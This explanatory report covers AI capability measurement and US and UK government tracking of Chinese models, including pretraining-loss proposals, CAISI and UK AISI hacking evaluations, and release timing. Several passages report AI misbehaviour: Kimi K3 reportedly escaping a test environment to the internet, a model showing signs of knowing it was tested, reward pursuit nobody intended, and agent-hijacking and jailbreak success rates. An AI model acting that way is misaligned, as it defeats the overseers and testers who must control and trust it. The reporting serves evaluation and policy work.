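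Eight months is the better estimate for difficult work that V4's developers had not prepared for, which is usually the kind of work a government wants to know about. For familiar kinds of problems, two months may be more accurate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known public alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, so it is calculated from each model's overall percentage score on each benchmark. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and collected other results from other sources, often testers who had used different software and settings. The index includes only models with results on more than three benchmarks.

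Epoch AI sets its capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.3, with an uncertainty range of 135.2 to 141.2, and OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3, with a range of 139.9 to 143.8. o1 was probably the better model, but this isn't certain because the ranges overlap.

Anyone can repeat the index's calculation, which is its great advantage. Its weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is plainly untrue but useful. They find the exceptions by looking for benchmarks where a model scores far from the formula's prediction. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models did better than predicted on images. The formula still predicts most scores fairly well, explaining on average 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks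 with more than 25 results.

Drawing a trend through the best score at each date, as Epoch does, can also mislead. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist writes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Drawing a separate line for each company is a better way to watch for the next surprise, because one company can accelerate for months before it takes the lead and moves the overall trend.

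Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so the page warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's.

### Pretraining loss as an early signal

All of these methods need a finished model and somebody to write the tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that AI companies should track how well their models predict text before any reinforcement learning. This measure needs neither a finished model nor a test writer.

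To measure how well a language model predicts text, a tester gives it text it has not seen and records the probability p it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

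Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. 机器之心 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest model on sale, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him admitting that he did not know what these capabilities would be and adding that "we may not be testing for them today".

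Loss is attractive for early warning mainly because a benchmark can only detect an ability that somebody thought to test, while a falling loss suggests that new abilities are coming before the later stages of training have begun. Cotra and Denain (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. This would be a useful lead time if Pachocki is right about the level of loss at which models become dangerous.

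The acceleration may be partly a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and the delayed improvements then arrived together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little held-out text.

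Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to stay above a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. For instance, they might first have to find a replacement for monitoring models' written reasoning.

A shared limit would require companies to measure loss in the same way. Suppose two equally good models read the same document, and each has a total loss of 900. If the first model's software splits the document into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second model's software splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, and it appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would solve it, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment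 was easy. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied in the post that disclosed the training compute of the 2026 Claude models. He considers loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but gave three reasons against using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 showed. The table lists the losses and Anthropic's index scores that 机器之心 reported next to Epoch's public scores. The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other.

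| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on version |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. The two indices differ by less than three points on every model here, despite the warning about comparing them. In Kaplan's own summary, loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

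Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Over the same period, its models rose from 126 to 152 on Epoch's index. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. A sudden fall in loss is therefore a good reason to look closely at a company, but the company still needs watching when its loss is flat.

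Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how training slows down towards the end, or add other training goals, with little or no harm to the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure would do a company almost no harm. To get a worse score on a general index, it would have to sell a worse model or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss subtler ones, and some changes would be hard to classify as cheating.

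Kaplan's contrast between the two measures holds best for models on sale. A company that uses a model only internally could test it in a weaker configuration than its staff use, and no customer would complain. A limit imposed from outside and based on a capability index would therefore need auditors too, and Kaplan proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

Kaplan also thinks that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended, especially if some of its thousands of training tasks contain mistakes. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the larger ones misbehaved less. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence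 is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing that it was being tested. He also concedes that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that the original post listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. Kaplan would keep loss as an early signal and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues favour a limit on loss as part of a larger scheme. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit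 held, and could then advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke it.

For early warning, there is a stronger case for publishing a model's loss than for limiting it. Companies have less reason to distort a figure they only report than one they must keep within a limit, and outsiders can use a published figure for free.

### The tester's effort and the model's preparation

A test score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Better tools and prompts raise scores without any change to the model, so Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on the same benchmarks.

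CAISI gave all the models the same token allowance and the same agent software, which lets a model run commands and read the results. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI suspects that its prompts, software and token limits are the reason. Equal conditions are right for measuring a lag between countries but less suitable for finding out how dangerous a model is, since a determined attacker would try many set-ups and keep the best one. CAISI's rerun of GPQA-Diamond matched DeepSeek's score, which shows that V4 was working properly on CAISI's machines. But GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions, so the match doesn't show that the agent software suited V4.

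Limited access can also lead testers to underestimate a model. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, seemed to have had only shallow access to that model before its release. Users have far more time than official testers and can apply techniques invented later, so they may bring out dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

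Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and contamination makes it look more capable. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, since people discuss well-known benchmarks online. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out.

CAISI's figures do not show that DeepSeek trained V4 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. V4 solved 74 percent of that benchmark and only 44 percent of the held-out PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had a similar drop, from 73 to 41 percent. If contamination explains V4's drop, it must have raised GPT-5.4 mini's public score about as much. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and still separates strong models from weaker ones. The figures are still a good argument for using held-out tests.

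### Worn-out tests and missing ones

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

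Item response theory shows why such a test is no longer useful. The information that a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is largest when p is 50 percent, and a task that the model solves 97 percent of the time gives about a ninth as much. A few badly marked questions could also produce the difference between 96 and 99 percent correct, which is a factor of four in the odds and, if all the tasks are equally hard, more than 250 points on CAISI's scale.

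At the other extreme, when a test is so hard that almost every model scores near zero, the scores don't show how close models are to succeeding. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An official who relied on such an estimate would expect a new ability to arrive later than it does.

METR tries to avoid both problems by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It has no upper limit, but the same proportional increase can be harder at one length than at another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to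 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fast rise in the lower range would exaggerate how quickly a model was improving.

Testers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so scores can rise faster than general usefulness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so the benchmark and workplace figures may measure different things, but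 the gap is too large to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Combining scores cannot reveal an ability that nobody tested. CAISI's nine benchmarks include hacking but omit other abilities, such as persuasion and the design of biological weapons. An average can also hide an ability that was tested. If a model matched GPT-5.5 in hacking and V4 in everything else, its average across the five domains would be 71 percent, compared with 63 for V4 and the same as Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only the average would mistake it for an ordinary model from two months earlier and miss that it was among the best in the world at hacking.

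## Can foreign models be tracked early enough?

Chinese developers don't have to show new models to the American or British government, so both governments mostly test Chinese models after they are released. CAISI published its first tests of Chinese models in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1, and has become much faster since.

| Model | Developer | Release | CAISI's report | Delay |
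|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

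The 253 days make CAISI look slower than it was. The White House didn't tell it to evaluate Chinese models until July 2025, more than five months after R1's release. Each later report has taken about a month, except the one on Kimi K3, which was faster. The K3 report covered only hacking, which partly explains its speed, but the GLM-5.3 report also covered only hacking and took 34 days.

Publication can also lag behind assessment. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. The government had halted CAISI's reports in June, so a finished assessment might not be published.

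A month is a long time in this field, even if it is quick for a government. DeepSeek had already made R1 obsolete by the time CAISI published the first government test of it. In CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, R1 fixed 25 percent of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, while V3.1, which DeepSeek released that August, fixed 55 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, R1 scored 17 percent and V3.1 scored 40 percent.

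Private testers are often quicker. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that within days of GLM-5.2's release, the security company Semgrep had found it roughly level with Anthropic's models at spotting software flaws. The article's headline likened it to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. But the quick tests and early headlines were about finding flaws, and missed how far GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview at the harder skill of exploiting them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw.

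Open weights make this testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran it on its own servers. It needed no permission from Z.ai, and Z.ai never saw the test questions. As with V4 Pro, CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's own scores. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics problems; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

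### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, but the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, Opus 4 fixed 67 percent of the bugs, while V3.1 fixed 55 percent.

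CAISI also tested how easily an outsider could misuse the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Jailbreaking means wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

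The report shows a clear American lead, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that American AI "dominates". But R1 was seven months older than GPT-5, so the fair comparison is with V3.1. The jailbreaking result also matters less than it seems, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards altogether, as CAISI later pointed out about GLM-5.2.

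In 2025, CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less to use. But by May 2026, it had found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI next tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though it still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. That is a little harsh, because although the two models tied on Cybench, K2 Thinking solved 50 percent of CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, compared with 37 percent for V3.1.

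Less than a year after the DeepSeek shock of January 2025, the best Chinese model, K2 Thinking, came from a different company. CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were reaching the domestic frontier. An agency that had responded to the shock by watching DeepSeek closely would have been watching the wrong company. Download counts would not have corrected the mistake, because in its first month K2 Thinking had only a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had.

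### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. In blind comparisons by the testing company Arena, developers preferred its website code to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes awe among developers and alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, but cautions that K3 had been available for only hours. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

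Moonshot's own claims were more modest than the reaction, acknowledging that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thought the scores exceptionally strong but suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks, somewhat weakening its general ability. Clark's company, Anthropic, competes with Moonshot, but government tests published that week gave his suspicion some support.

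UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July. They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, consists of 41 flaws found since 2023 in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives each flaw and builds the most powerful exploit it can, and its score is the share of milestones it reaches. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

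| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking but far behind the strongest American ones. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

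K3 might have been able to do it despite the zero in the table. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still fail on all of them about one time in twenty. The single complete run gives an even less precise estimate, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even at a 10 percent success rate, someone who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

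*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists several other limits. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms and was built with a way in. The institutes also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers can't get the results in the last column. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that averages 17 steps has therefore done less than half the work.

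The margins of error that testers publish can be too small. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave the model's ExploitBench score as 21.4 percent, plus or minus 0.9. The K3 report, published six days later, gave it as 24.4 percent. Differences in how testers run a benchmark evidently shift scores by more than the published margin, though not by nearly enough to close a gap of 44 points.

### Why the eleven days mattered

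At launch, K3 was a hosted model, meaning that customers could use it only by sending requests to servers that Moonshot controlled. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown.

While a model is only hosted, its developer can watch for misuse, strengthen the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can do any of this to the copies. A government can test a hosted model as soon as it goes on sale, like any other customer. An outsider's test of the public model could therefore change what the developer releases only between the hosted launch and the release of the weights. For K3, this period lasted eleven days, and the joint report used seven of them.

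There were four days left to act. Moonshot could have delayed releasing the weights or trained K3 to refuse more requests, but neither government could make it do so, and it kept to its schedule. On 27 July the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The report was still useful to people defending computer networks because it showed, after a week of headlines about Chinese parity, that K3 was much weaker at hacking than at coding.

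The institutes ran only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They did not elaborate, but a likely reason is that a developer can read any question sent to its servers and later train on it. UK AISI planned to run its standard hacking tasks on K3 once it could download the weights.

A week of testing also cannot cover everything a model might do. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The joint report had measured K3's skill at attacking networks when told to, but not its tendency to leave a test environment without being told to.

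Z.ai then gave governments a better opportunity when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks. It used the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told reporters that no Chinese developer seemed to have publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

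CAISI reported on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were due, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The two extra weeks of preparation had not achieved much. Z.ai might have learned this from an outside test during those weeks, while it still controlled the only copies of the weights.

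### Signals before a launch

No test can start until the developer offers the model to somebody. Earlier warning has to come from indirect evidence, and the kinds analysts have suggested vary widely in what they reveal.

Technical papers are the most detailed source. DeepSeek mentioned the R1 series in its V3 report 25 days before releasing R1. But developers choose what to publish and when. Moonshot promised its K3 paper with the weights, so the paper could not have given advance warning of the launch. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.2 covered the model's coding but not its hacking, the ability that most worried governments. The company published no hacking scores, although CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking.

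A preview is better than a paper because outsiders can test it. DeepSeek's preview of R1 came 68 days before the market panic, and K3's hosted launch came 11 days before its weights. Some releases leave almost no time between launch and open weights. Sivesind dates the release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June and CAISI dates its open weights to 16 June, a gap of three days at most.

Hiring, offices and money can show which companies are serious, but the best evidence for this is thin and comes from hindsight. The Cipher Brief's article on the DeepSeek surprise says that the Chinese profiles of 2023 described DeepSeek's research ambitions and its new office of 1,950 square metres. At ten square metres a person, that is room for about 200 people, who could be a strong research group or a mediocre one. Publicly listed companies reveal more. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI's report on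 GLM-5.2 notes that the company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. Those figures would put Z.ai on any watch list, but analysts couldn't use them to distinguish GLM-5.2 from the far more dangerous GLM-5.3.

Local subsidies have the same weakness. An analyst who followed Hangzhou's computing subsidies to DeepSeek would have missed Z.ai, which is in Beijing. National policy is a better guide to how Chinese companies will release their models than to how good the models will be. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". An official who took this instruction seriously would have expected strong Chinese models to have open weights.

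Intelligence agencies could in principle learn about a model before its developer announces it, and they are the only source on this list that could reveal a model the developer means to keep secret. How often they succeed is classified. The Cipher Brief argues that most of their effort still goes to traditional threats, and that the rules make it hard for analysts to talk to American AI companies. Those rules treat a conversation with an American engineer as foreign intelligence collection, which requires a strict review. Analysts who can't easily consult engineers will have trouble judging whether a Chinese result is impressive.

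### When a rival trains on your model

American developers may see signs of a new Chinese model that governments can't. To distil an American model, a Chinese company has to collect a great many of its answers, and the American company can notice unusual accounts. This could give warning while the new model is still in training. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fake accounts to collect answers from American models.

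In K3's case, the accusation became public only after the launch, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and used Nvidia chips that the US does not allow China to buy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the hacking results support the distillation charge. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general knowledge and coding but little about exploits, which is roughly the profile K3 had.

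The argument is plausible but weak. K3 would look the same if Moonshot had focused on coding because customers pay for it. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking skills, only a month later. Whatever that model learned from, American filters did not keep the ability out of China for long.

Developers' evidence is limited too. They can see who requested their models' answers but not which model was trained on them, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Some answers also spread without a suspicious account requesting them. OpenAI could not have noticed DeepSeek collecting answers that were already on the web pages used to train V3.

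### Forecasting from a measured lag

The other way to anticipate a launch is to forecast it from the capability lag. If Chinese or open-weight models usually trail the American frontier by L months, they should gain a new American ability L months after it appears. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag in hacking as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools.

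UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag was 4 to 7 months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, released in April and June 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and UK AISI counted it among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. The arrival date of an open-weight equivalent would test both figures. The older lag implied a date between October 2026 and February 2027, and the newer one implied August to November 2026.

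GLM-5.3's weights were due on 28 August. According to Anthropic, its hacking ability resembled that of Mythos Preview. A bank using the older, longer lag estimate would have expected at least another month to prepare. UK AISI published the shorter estimate in July, so anyone who read it promptly had about a month's notice that the expected date had moved up. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it sells closed models and benefits from fear of open ones. CAISI found only that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models, which is a weaker claim than equality with Mythos Preview. Even so, the shorter estimate gave the better forecast.

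A shrinking lag causes an error even when the latest measurement is correct. Suppose the lag is L₀ today and falls by k months every month. An ability that appears at the frontier today reaches the followers after T months, when the lag has shrunk to exactly T:

T = L₀ − kT, so T = L₀ / (1 + k)

The midpoint of UK AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year, so k is about 0.2. If L₀ is 5.5 months, the ability arrives after 4.6 months, about four weeks sooner than the measured lag suggests. The ranges are wide and k is estimated from very few models, so this example shows the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

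The error can also go the other way. If followers can't yet copy a leap at the frontier, the lag grows by a month every month until one of them does. UK AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution that month might have persuaded an official that followers still couldn't copy the leap, but GLM-5.3 came out a month later.

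There is also no single lag to extrapolate, as the estimates of two and eight months for V4 Pro showed. UK AISI found V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. Someone worried about hacking should therefore use a lag measured on hacking. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

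For some defenders, what a freely available model can already do matters more than how far it trails the frontier. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. A test of what the model could do to a bank's network might have helped those banks, unlike an estimate of how far DeepSeek trailed Anthropic.

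### Proposals for a permanent watch

After the DeepSeek shock, Fist asked Congress for a team that could analyse foreign models before they made headlines. The team would predict the abilities of unreleased models from published research, code and other clues, and combine intelligence reports with the knowledge of American developers. It would also forecast the models' consequences for hacking and biology, interpret foreign chip designs, and advise on export controls. Fist suggested housing the team at NIST, which can hire flexibly and pays relatively well, perhaps inside the institute that later became CAISI.

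The Cipher Brief proposed that an intelligence agency do similar work, by turning a small office under the Director of National Intelligence into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The centre would analyse secret and public sources, guide collection and deal with private companies. The Director would also brief Congress and the public every year on the most important technologies. There is little public sign that the centre was created. In September 2026, three existing agencies issued the joint advisory that the House committee drew on: the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's main cybersecurity agency. In November the committee was still recommending that the government share more information about threats.

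The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had more effect, though its wording had little to do with early warning. In it, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as Khanna quotes it. NIST described the task more broadly, including foreign systems' capabilities and security flaws, and CAISI has moved steadily towards that broader task. It measured censorship in its first two reports, but its report on GLM-5.2 has sections on general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, and none on censorship. Khanna objected that CAISI had abandoned part of its instructions. The objection is fair as far as propaganda is concerned, but the change made the reports more useful for early warning.

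CAISI has done this work with few people and little stability. It had one director for four days in April 2026 and another for about three months, and has had only an acting head since July. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research.

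CAISI therefore took on the testing that Fist wanted, in the place Fist suggested. Its published reports do not show that it has also taken on the forecasting, because every Chinese model in them was already on sale or free to download. That gap will matter more if Chinese developers become less open. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI could not download those models, and the government would depend on the kinds of evidence that have so far given it the least warning.

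## What do government tests before release reveal, and to whom?

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the developer tests a model before its general release. American companies let the American and British governments do this with some of their models. If the testers find something alarming, the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. No federal law requires American companies to take part, so what officials learn depends on the terms each company accepts.

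### How a test works

In earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised NIST access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for any public account of the test results.

The government and the developer then have to agree on how testers will access the model. Testers can send questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, or run the model in a secure facility, which keeps the questions private but requires the developer to trust the government with its most valuable property. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects limits on the government's access to model weights to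 matter to many developers deciding whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that attackers might target the sensitive details collected in federal systems.

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what a customer could get from the product, while testing with them off shows what the model itself can do, which matters if somebody steals it or finds a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's releases of June 2026 show why testers need both. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The two should perform similarly with the safeguards off, so only a test of the safeguards could show whether Fable 5 was fit for general sale.

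Governments can test an unfinished model sooner, but further training may make it more capable, so a reassuring result may not apply to the released version. Testing the finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them.

Testers tell the developer what they found. Some of this reaches the public through the system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks that the company publishes at release. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that the British tests find real problems, but weaker evidence against CAISI, because it may have reported flaws that nobody published.

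### From the first agreements to the present

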